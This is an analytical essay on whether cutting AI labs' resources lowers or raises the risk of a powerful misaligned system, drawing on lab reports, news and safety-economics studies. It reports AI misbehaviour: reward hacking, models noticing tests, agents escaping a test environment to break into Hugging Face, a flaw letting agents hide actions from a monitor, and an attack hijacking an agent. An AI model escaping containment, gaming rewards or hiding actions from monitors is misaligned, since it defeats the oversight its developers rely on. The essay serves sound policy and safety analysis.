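# Does cutting an AI lab's resources lower or raise the risk of a powerful, misaligned system?

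## The question and the two opposed arguments

An AI lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist at a given time. This takes a great deal of compute (the chips and chip-hours used to train, test and run models), money and skilled staff. People who worry that a future AI system could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether cutting a lab's resources makes the world safer. Some argue that a lab with less compute or money builds weaker models, and that weaker models are less dangerous. Others point out that the people trying to make models safe mostly work at the same labs and depend on the same chips and budget, so their work may be the first to be cut when investment falls.

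If tobacco companies paid for the research into why smoking causes cancer, taking money away from them would also take it away from cancer research. But nobody should rely on a tobacco company for cancer research, and closing the company would remove the cause of the disease. That is a good reply for cigarettes, but it would be weaker if the company might learn to make them harmless, and weaker still if its customers would simply move to a competitor that had no interest in trying. Both complications arise with AI, because a lab might learn to make its systems safe, and its customers might move to a competitor that isn't trying to.

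### How a lab turns resources into a model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that need different mixes of resources. Workers first collect and clean the training data, which takes a lot of labour. In pre-training, the lab feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so a shortage of compute severely limits this stage. In post-training, staff refine the raw model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, which takes only moderate compute but a lot of human work. Finally, the lab joins the model to other software, releases it and watches for problems.

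Money matters mainly because it pays for chips and staff. Anthropic (2026), the lab that makes the Claude models, announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion, which it expected to spend on safety research and more compute, among other things. According to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. That comes to over $40 billion, around two thirds of the amount raised, though either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Labs also borrow. In *AI #192*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi mentions a $63 billion debt deal that Anthropic struck to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips.

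Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that splits one stock of compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research is part of safety work, which is any work that makes a misaligned or harmful system less likely: alignment research (the attempt to give systems the aims their developers intend), testing, monitoring and security. A lab's safety share is the fraction of its compute, money or staff that goes to safety work.

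### "Misaligned" and "powerful"

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* also counts conflict with the intentions of users or society. Misalignment can happen because developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn from training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

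A misaligned agent that misses a coin hurts no one, but a powerful system is capable enough that its misalignment could cause a catastrophe. The relevant abilities include hiding its behaviour from the people who monitor it, carrying out long plans without help, and evading attempts to shut it down. The report adds that, for a catastrophe to occur, people must also deploy the system somewhere it has, or can gain, the access it needs to do harm.

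### What counts as a cut

"Cutting a lab's resources" covers events that have little in common, and it is worth asking of any proposed cut which resource goes, whether one lab loses it or all labs do, and who takes it away. Customers can cancel their subscriptions to one lab's products. Investors can decline to fund its next round. Staff can resign, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did in February 2026. A government can impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the compute that any lab may use for training or research. (Labs could also agree on a cap among themselves.)

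Ways of cutting a lab's resources differ in which labs they affect and what they take away. A boycott targets one lab, while a compute cap also binds its rivals. When a safety researcher resigns, the lab loses safety work directly but keeps all its compute. Losing a chip contract may slow the next training run without shrinking the safety team. The effect of a cut also depends heavily on the lab's slack, meaning the resources it has beyond what it needs to keep up with rivals and pay its obligations. A lab with plenty of slack may be barely affected by a cut that would force a lab with less to choose between its safety team and its next model.

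Managers can also shrink safety work without any cut to the lab's resources. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, this was a reorganisation inside a very rich lab. It would be evidence about the lab's priorities, but only indirect evidence about what the lab would do with less money.

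### Splitting the risk in two

Let *p* be the chance that someone builds a powerful system by a given date, and let *q* be the chance that the system is misaligned if someone builds it. Then the chance of a powerful, misaligned system by that date is *p* × *q*.

Suppose that before a cut, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.20, so the risk is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The cut slows development, which lowers *p* to 0.4, but it also damages safety work, which raises *q*. If *q* rises to 0.35, the risk increases to 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. If *q* rises only to 0.25, the risk falls to 0.10. The break-even value of *q* is 0.30, which leaves the risk at 0.12. These numbers are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates of the real chances.

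In general, a cut lowers the risk as long as *q* grows by a smaller factor than *p* shrinks. In the example, *p* shrinks by a factor of 1.5, so the cut lowers the risk if *q* grows by less than half. If a cut barely slows anything, *q* can grow much less before the risk rises. For instance, if *p* only falls from 0.6 to 0.55, *q* must stay below about 0.22.

*p* is the probability that anyone builds the system, not just the lab whose resources are cut. If a rival takes over the lab's lost customers and chips, *p* may return to 0.6. Even with the lower value of 0.25 for *q*, the risk would then be 0.15, which is higher than at the start. *p* also depends on the date. A system that nobody builds by 2030 may arrive in 2032, and the benefit of that two-year delay depends on how much safety work anyone does during it. The delay could even do harm if it creates an overhang, meaning unused hardware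 or methods that allow a sudden jump in capability once a limit ends.

The product also gives only the chance that a dangerous system exists. It doesn't account for how much damage the system would do or whether good monitoring would catch it in time.

### The argument for cutting

The case for cutting can be put in four premises and a conclusion:

1. The danger from AI rises with capability.
2. Capability rises with resources.
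3. A cut lowers capability more than it lowers safety.
4. Nobody else fills the gap.
5. Therefore, a cut lowers the risk of a powerful, misaligned system.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expect existential risk, including the risk of human extinction, to grow as developers devote more compute to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act on their own to pursue goals. They give two reasons. First, a system can only escape human control if it is good enough at things like hacking and deception, and more compute makes that more likely. Second, a system that has escaped can do more harm with more computing power, for example by designing biological weapons or controlling robots.

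Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that AI systems of the time became more prone to misalignment and deception as developers trained them with more compute. If so, compute raises *q* as well as *p*, and a cut might lower both. But this evidence gives the argument limited support, because *q* concerns systems that are already powerful, and a poorer lab that reaches the same level of capability a year late has not obviously built a better-behaved system. Their claim about compute also applies only to agents built by current methods. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and they argue that more compute would make such a system safer.

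In Gan's model, the pace of capability research responds less than proportionally to compute. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research reduces the pace to about 71 percent of what it was. Gan assumed this figure rather than measuring it, but if it is even roughly right, a cut delays capability research less than its size suggests.

Support for slowing down is wider than support for cutting labs' resources across the board. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In November 2026 Zvi noted in *AI #195* a protest at Anthropic and lawsuits aiming to make AI companies stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, which addresses nations rather than labs, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that no country should race to build AGI (AI that at least matches the most competent humans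 in every cognitive domain), partly because speed leaves less room for caution and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed.

Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for slower development, with the time this buys going to safety research. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has written a second essay on what legislation should contain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that labs reserve minimum shares of their compute for safety research and for customers. Both proposals are designed to slow capability research while protecting safety work, and neither requires a lab to be short of money. Someone can therefore support them without believing that a lab that ran out of money would also cut capability research more than safety research.

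### The argument against cutting

The opposing case is shorter:

1. Safety work needs resources.
2. A lab that is short of resources cuts safety work first.
3. Such a lab can still reach dangerous capability.
4. Therefore, a cut raises the risk of a powerful, misaligned system.

*Hot take*, a forum post, argues bluntly that it will be impossible to do anything "without money, compute, or clout", and concludes that no plan for alignment will work unless OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic carries it out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a more careful version of this argument, which they report as a case for racing but do not endorse. In this version, alignment researchers need capable systems to study, because results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Capable systems may also do some of the alignment research themselves. If progress in alignment depends on progress at the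 frontier in these ways, slowing the frontier also slows alignment, and the delay is worth less than it seems.

A lab under pressure may cut safety first, because making a system safe takes money or time or reduces performance, a burden known as the safety tax. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), falling behind competitors probably threatens many AI firms' survival more than legal liability for a rare disaster does. Managers who think this way will protect the next model before they protect the team that tests it. Fortune (2024) reported, from half a dozen sources, that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a safety team and then repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. But OpenAI was not short of money at the time, so the episode is better evidence that safety work gets low priority in general than that a lack of resources is the cause.

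Some safety work also pays for itself. Customers want models that follow instructions and do not leak their data, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which a provider invests in safety because it can then charge business customers more. That economic model leaves out catastrophic risk, the risk at issue here. Research into whether an AI model is hiding its aims is harder to sell, and a lab short of cash may well drop it and keep only the safety work that brings in revenue.

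A lab that loses staff or revenue may still be able to build a dangerously capable system, because it may keep most of its chips and can borrow from others' progress. One way to borrow is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that distillation spreads advanced capabilities cheaply but cannot advance the frontier by itself, since someone must first build the more capable model. A lab in financial trouble could therefore stay close behind the leaders for longer than one would expect from its budget.

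The conclusion of the case against cutting does not follow even if all its premises are true. In the invented example, safety work has suffered after the cut (*q* is 0.25) and a powerful system remains quite possible (*p* is 0.4), yet the risk has fallen from 0.12 to 0.10. The argument also needs the premise that *q* grows by a larger factor than *p* shrinks. The case for cutting does include a premise about relative size, that capability loses more than safety, but the link between compute and danger does not support it. Supporting it requires evidence about what labs actually give up when they have fewer resources.

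## What safety work uses: compute, money and people

The case against cutting a lab's resources starts from the premise that safety work needs them. This is hard to deny but too vague to settle the question, because a cut can take away chips, money or people, and different kinds of safety work use these in very different amounts. Some kinds also require access to the lab's newest model.

### What each kind of work needs

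Alignment training is the kind of safety work closest to ordinary model-building. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. A model may learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the lab responds by improving the scoring so that cheating earns a lower score, training models to be honest about what they have done, and covering more situations in which a model could damage outside systems. This work happens during the training run, so it uses some of that run's chips, and only people with access to the model in training can do it. It is also hard to separate from capability research, because better scoring makes a model more useful as well as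 safer, so a lab could count the cost as either safety or capability spending.

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, to work out what it is doing and why. They can develop their methods on small models that anyone can download, but to learn about a particular frontier model they need its internals, which labs guard closely. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Tools based on interpretability research can take little compute to run. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, starts with simple detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to checks that use more compute.

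In pre-release testing, staff or outsiders give a model tasks and study what it does. This was fairly simple when models only answered questions. OpenAI points out in its guidance on outside evaluations that an agent's performance also depends on its environment and on its "harness", the software through which it uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Testers therefore have to build a realistic environment and pay for long runs in it. They need to be able to run the model, but often they don't need to see inside it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes, for example, how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to an OpenAI agent and later attacked the released version. Its team found two security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time.

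Testing only a model's outward behaviour may not show whether it is safe, because the model might detect that it is being tested. Anthropic admits in its draft stock-market prospectus that this puts a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge a model's safety, according to The Indian Express's summary of a Reuters review of the draft. To get round this, testers may need training records and interpretability tools, which require much deeper access.

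Monitoring means watching models while they work and stopping them if necessary. It requires access to the running model, and the compute it takes grows with how much the model runs. Security work mostly takes engineers' time. In August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had critical hacking abilities, it listed the main components of this work. They include isolated test environments, restricted network access, and encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

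The biggest drawback of security may be delay. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped many of its research jobs and restarted them one by one under stricter controls. In August it wrote that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of jobs were still waiting. It was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first, so the security work had delayed safety research too.

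### Fixed costs, growing costs and human attention

Some safety work takes a roughly fixed amount of resources for each new model. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute a year and uses 30 of them, or 3 percent, to test one new model. If the lab shrinks to 500 units, the same tests take 6 percent.

The compute needed for monitoring grows with the activity being monitored. Suppose a lab uses 40 percent of its compute to run models that need monitoring, and monitoring adds 20 percent to this. A lab with 1,000 units of compute then uses 80 units to monitor 400, and a lab with 500 units uses 40 to monitor 200. Monitoring takes 8 percent of the total in both cases.

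Together, testing and monitoring use 110 units of the larger lab's compute, or 11 percent, and 70 units of the smaller lab's, or 14 percent. If the managers keep the safety share at 11 percent after the cut, they have 55 units for work that needs 70. If they run the tests first, they have 25 units left for monitoring that needs 40, so more than a third of the activity goes unmonitored. (These numbers are invented, like those for *p* and *q*.) Halving safety work along with everything else can therefore do some of the damage that opponents of cuts predict, even if the lab doesn't cut safety work first.

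The smaller lab can avoid this by releasing models less often. If it trains a new one every two years instead of every year, testing takes 15 units a year, and 55 units cover everything. Training smaller models would also help, because each test run would use fewer chips. But the lab may not want to slow down. Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to remain competitive. A lab that keeps its release pace after a cut has to cover the fixed costs of safety from a smaller budget.

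Human attention follows neither pattern. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released about its own agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system checked completed work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reached a person.

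So people read about one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the number of agents doubled and the reviewers could still read only 50 transcripts a week, they would read one in 4,000. More compute would keep the automated checks running, but the lab would rely on them for more of the work.

A lab needs some staff on call however little it runs its models. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This requires people who understand the system to be available at all hours, so a lab that halves its compute cannot simply halve that group.

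### What the published figures measure

The 20 percent figure for monitoring comes from OpenAI, which estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. It happens during training as well as after release, because a model in reinforcement learning (RL) has to attempt tasks before an algorithm can score the attempts. OpenAI requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model runs with tools.

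The 20 percent is compute added to the work that the system monitors. For every 100 units of monitored inference, OpenAI uses about 20 more for monitoring, which is a sixth of the 120 units in total and a smaller fraction of all the lab's compute. Some readers took the figure to mean that a fifth of OpenAI's chips now go to safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, for instance, writes of "dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" to the job. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that OpenAI has not said that it gives 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The figure is also unrelated to the lab's older pledge of a fifth of its compute for safety, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives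 US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab does not plan to bill customers for the monitoring, so OpenAI bears the cost itself, at least for now. This makes the monitoring a clear case of a safety tax, and one that a lab could reduce quickly by monitoring less.

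Anthropic has released a figure that comes closer to showing the share of compute that goes to safety. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the lab's research is done by AI, how well the lab oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Mint, about 6 percent of the compute that the lab used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. For AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12 percent.

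News outlets disagree about what the second number, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research of any kind. The Indian Express and Mint take it as safety work's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* does too, giving a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research. This reading is probably right. If it is, safety work gets twice as large a share of the compute used for AI-driven research as it gets of research compute overall.

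Both percentages are shares of the lab's research and development compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. They come from a single week and could change a good deal if a large training run started or ended. Anthropic expects them to shift if labs agree to slow down.

A small share of compute does not necessarily mean a small safety effort. As 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic warned that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so the percentage does not directly measure the whole effort. A safety researcher who spends a month on an experiment with a small model uses few chip-hours. Figures for safety spending on staff and other costs would give a fuller picture. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, and about 42 percent on everything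 else, but the draft prospectus does not include a figure for safety research. Anthropic does acknowledge in the prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, which supports the premise that a shortage would matter.

The number of papers a lab publishes is a poor measure of its safety effort. Engineers can spend months isolating research jobs from the internet without writing a paper, and labs keep some findings private. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A lab could also publish more without trying harder, since AI tools reduce the work of running experiments and writing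 papers. The evidence on safety effort is no better than the evidence on the automation of AI research. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, complains in *When AI Builds AI* that the latter depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

### Can compute replace safety staff?

If AI agents can do safety research, a lab might make up for losing some of its researchers by using more chips. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 and describes in *When AI builds itself*. The experiment concerned a long-standing worry about alignment, that people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can imitate that situation by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

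A good supervision method closes most of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one 80, for example, a method that brought the strong model to 70 would close half the gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on the problem in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results through a common forum. They closed 97 percent of the gap, compared with about 23 percent for two human researchers who had worked on it for a week.

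The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, or around 89 hours each, which is less than four days of continuous running. Their compute cost $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans, who would have worked about 80 hours in total in an ordinary working week. Still, a lab can buy another 700 hours of agent time in an afternoon, and it can't hire experienced alignment researchers nearly as quickly.

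The result has more serious limitations. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those in Anthropic's products. The problem also suited the agents unusually well, because every attempt produced a score they could use to tell whether they were getting closer. Much safety work has no such score. For example, an interpretability researcher studying whether a model is hiding its aims has no known correct answer to check against.

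In the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, compute was a poor substitute for people. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

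AI models' research judgement may be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments in its researchers' work where a person had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate model, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model of November 2025 above the person's choice in 51 percent of cases, and that of its best model of April 2026 in 64 percent. But because Anthropic chose only moments when the person had done poorly, this does not show that the models have better judgement than people overall. Using one AI model to grade another is also an awkward way to establish whether people can trust AI models with safety research.

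For now, compute can replace staff on safety problems that have a clear score, but it is a poor replacement for the people who choose the problems and decide whether to believe the results. A lab that loses researchers but keeps its chips may therefore lose less safety research than it would have a few years ago, while losing chips may do more damage than it used to because researchers now rely on AI agents.

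But $18,000 is a trivial sum for a frontier lab. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2025 would have paid for about 400,000 experiments of that size. Work on full-sized models costs more, but only a very poor lab would be unable to afford the cheaper experiments. If a frontier lab stopped running them, it would more likely be because managers wanted the staff or chips for something else.

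The same agents speed up capability research. Anthropic asks its models to make a small training program run faster, and in April 2026 the best of them made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. So replacing staff with compute favours safety only if the lab decides to use the compute for safety.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

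Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument for racing which holds that alignment researchers may need capable systems to study. If that is right, a lab that falls behind the frontier also falls behind in safety research, however much it spends.

This argument has some merit, because some kinds of misbehaviour only appear in capable models. A weaker agent would have stayed inside OpenAI's test environment because it couldn't get out, and researchers would have learned nothing about whether it was inclined to try. To study models that behave differently when they notice a test, researchers need a model that can tell a test from real use. A method that closed nearly the whole gap in the April experiment worked less well on production-scale models, and researchers could only discover this by trying it on one.

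But researchers can study frontier models without building new ones. In August 2026, while OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold, the lab did smaller training runs and evaluations to assess how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It evidently still had plenty to learn from its existing models.

The failure to transfer in April also has a less pessimistic reading. Agents searched for methods on cheap models and needed the expensive model only to check the best method. If this works in general, most alignment research could be done at a lab well behind the frontier, or outside the labs altogether, with occasional access to a large model for the final check. How well it works depends on how often methods pass that check, and one experiment is not enough to estimate this.

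A defender of the argument might reply that even the best current model is a poor guide to the systems that could cause a catastrophe, because those systems do not exist yet. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every model short of the dangerous one. Taken to its conclusion, it would mean that researchers can only learn to make a dangerous system safe by building it first. Slower development would at least give them longer to study each model before the next arrives.

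This reply applies better to an industry-wide slowdown than to a cut at a single lab. If only one lab loses resources, it keeps its old models, but its safety team may have no access to the internals of its rivals' new models.

### Can people outside the lab do the work?

Money for safety work can come from outside a lab's own budget. The UK government's Alignment Project funds alignment research by outside groups. METR has about 30 staff and gets most of its money from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. If outsiders could do everything a lab's safety team does, taking money from labs would not threaten safety work, since governments and donors could pay for it.

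Small outside teams can find things that a lab has missed. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks to review OpenAI's monitoring. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI had far more staff and money than the two researchers, who contributed attention and a fresh view at little cost.

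In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

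Critics say the access is too narrow. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who points out that none of the assessors can read the lab's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. Von Arx argues that talking to staff matters because they can tell an assessor what she has overlooked. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

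OpenAI also has some control over what the public learns. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but it may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. That is better than the terms of the summer review, under which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

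Wider access would still leave part of the work with the lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the lab's safety claims or add to the evidence for them. If an assessor finds that training rewards deception, only the lab's staff can change the training, and they need time to do it. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it uses, but the two groups had not verified this.

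Safety work with outside funding still depends on the labs' compute. OpenAI supplies Apollo's team with models, training data, tools and the compute for independent tests. METR accepts no money from the major AI companies, but it gets free computing credits from them in exchange for helping to test their models. A lab that ran short of compute could keep its promise to admit assessors but give them much less compute for their tests.

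## What labs give up when money is short, and what they do when it is plentiful

A lab that runs short of money might cut safety work, postpone its next model, drop a product or borrow more. Opponents of cutting a lab's resources assume that it will cut safety work first. There is little direct evidence of what frontier labs do when money is short, because there are few of them and they have mostly been growing fast. Older industries have better data on whether companies become less safe as they become poorer. Evidence from the labs mainly shows what happens when money is plentiful.

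### Why a very large lab may have no slack

Slack depends on what a lab needs as well as on what it has, so it is quite different from size. Suppose a large lab takes in $100 billion a year and needs $97 billion of it for chip contracts, wages and models that match its rivals'. A small lab takes in $2 billion and needs $1.2 billion. If both lose 5 percent of their income, the large lab is $2 billion short, while the small one still has $700 million to spare. (These labs are invented.)

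A lab can also have plenty of one resource and none of another to spare. It may have plenty of cash while all its chips are busy serving customers or training the next model, and new data centres take time to build. A safety team that asks for chips at such a lab faces a shortage even though the lab has money.

Budgets inside a rich company can be tight too. In 2005 an explosion killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery of BP, one of the largest oil companies in the world. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs.

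### Airlines and factories with less money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits and accidents of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She measured profit by operating margin, roughly the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. She used the previous year's margin so that the results would not simply reflect accidents reducing profits. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience and the general improvement in safety over the period. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

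This first estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. That comparison matters because some managers may be good at both making money and preventing accidents, in which case taking money away from them would not make them careless.

The effect also seems to depend on the size of the airline. Among the smallest airlines in the sample, the same rise in margin was associated with about 16 to 21 percent fewer accidents, while among the largest there was no clear effect. The accident data were too sparse to establish this difference, but data on less serious incidents showed it too. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may have found it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, may have watched them more closely.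 If the second explanation is right, outside enforcement can protect safety when money is short.

Cohn and Wardlaw studied worker injuries at 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies, using US government records for 2002 to 2009. When a workplace appeared more than once, they could compare its injuries as its parent company's debt changed. When debt rose by about 22 percent of the company's assets (one standard deviation), the next year's injury rate was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries bad enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

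Companies still don't take on debt at random, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 a temporary tax cut allowed US companies to bring foreign profits home cheaply. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due could not easily replace them. When oil prices rose, oil companies had more money to spend on their other businesses. The results of the three tests broadly support the conclusion that more cash means fewer injuries, and imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by about 8 to 12 percent. The oil test is the weakest, since it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies.

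Safety spending may be easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A manager who cancels a training course saves money this quarter, and the accident it would have prevented may be years away. Cohn and Wardlaw add that serious accidents are rare, so managers find it hard to justify to investors the cost of preventing them. Both points apply more strongly to research on whether some future AI system might deceive its developers.

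These studies support the claim that safety suffers when money is short, but they do not show that companies cut safety spending *first*. Rose could not observe what airlines spent on safety, and Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies generally do not track such spending. Injuries would probably rise whether a company cut all its spending by a tenth or cut only safety.

The effects are also modest. If a cut raised *q*, the chance that a powerful system is misaligned, by very roughly 12 percent, *q* would go from 0.20 to 0.224 in the earlier example. To break even, the cut would need to reduce *p*, the chance that someone builds a powerful system, only from 0.6 to about 0.54. On these numbers, a cut that slowed development appreciably would lower the risk. The argument against cutting requires safety to be much more sensitive to money at AI labs than it is at airlines or factories.

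### When business is good

Some researchers have found the opposite pattern. In a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe, companies with more debt had *fewer* violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can save money in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. These objections are reasonable, but they do not refute a more careful study of mining.

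Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, point out that a rise in the price of what a company sells does two things. It brings in money that the company can spend on safety, but it also makes every hour spent on safety more expensive, because workers could have spent it producing. In their model, a mine chooses how much to produce and how much safety equipment to rent so as to maximise:

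profit = price × output − cost per accident × accidents − rent × equipment

Accidents rise with output and fall with training and equipment. When the price goes up, the mine produces more and spends less time on training, because training takes workers away from production. Both changes cause more accidents. But lenders now see a healthier business, so the mine can rent equipment more cheaply, and better equipment prevents accidents. The total number of accidents could rise or fall.

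Charles and colleagues matched about thirty years of prices for 16 metals with quarterly records from US mines. This is a good test because a single mine has little influence on world prices. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, its workers' total hours rose by 0.33 percent in the next quarter, and injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent. New workers and longer hours did not fully explain the increase in injuries. Government inspectors also found more safety violations when prices rose, including some they attributed to negligence or wilful disregard of the rules.

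This seems to contradict Cohn and Wardlaw, but Charles and colleagues reconcile the two results by looking at companies that mine more than one metal. If a company's copper mine has a good year, its zinc mine may get some of the money even if the price of zinc hasn't risen. In such cases, injuries at the second mine fell. Extra money alone made mines safer, but a boom in demand for their own product made them more dangerous.

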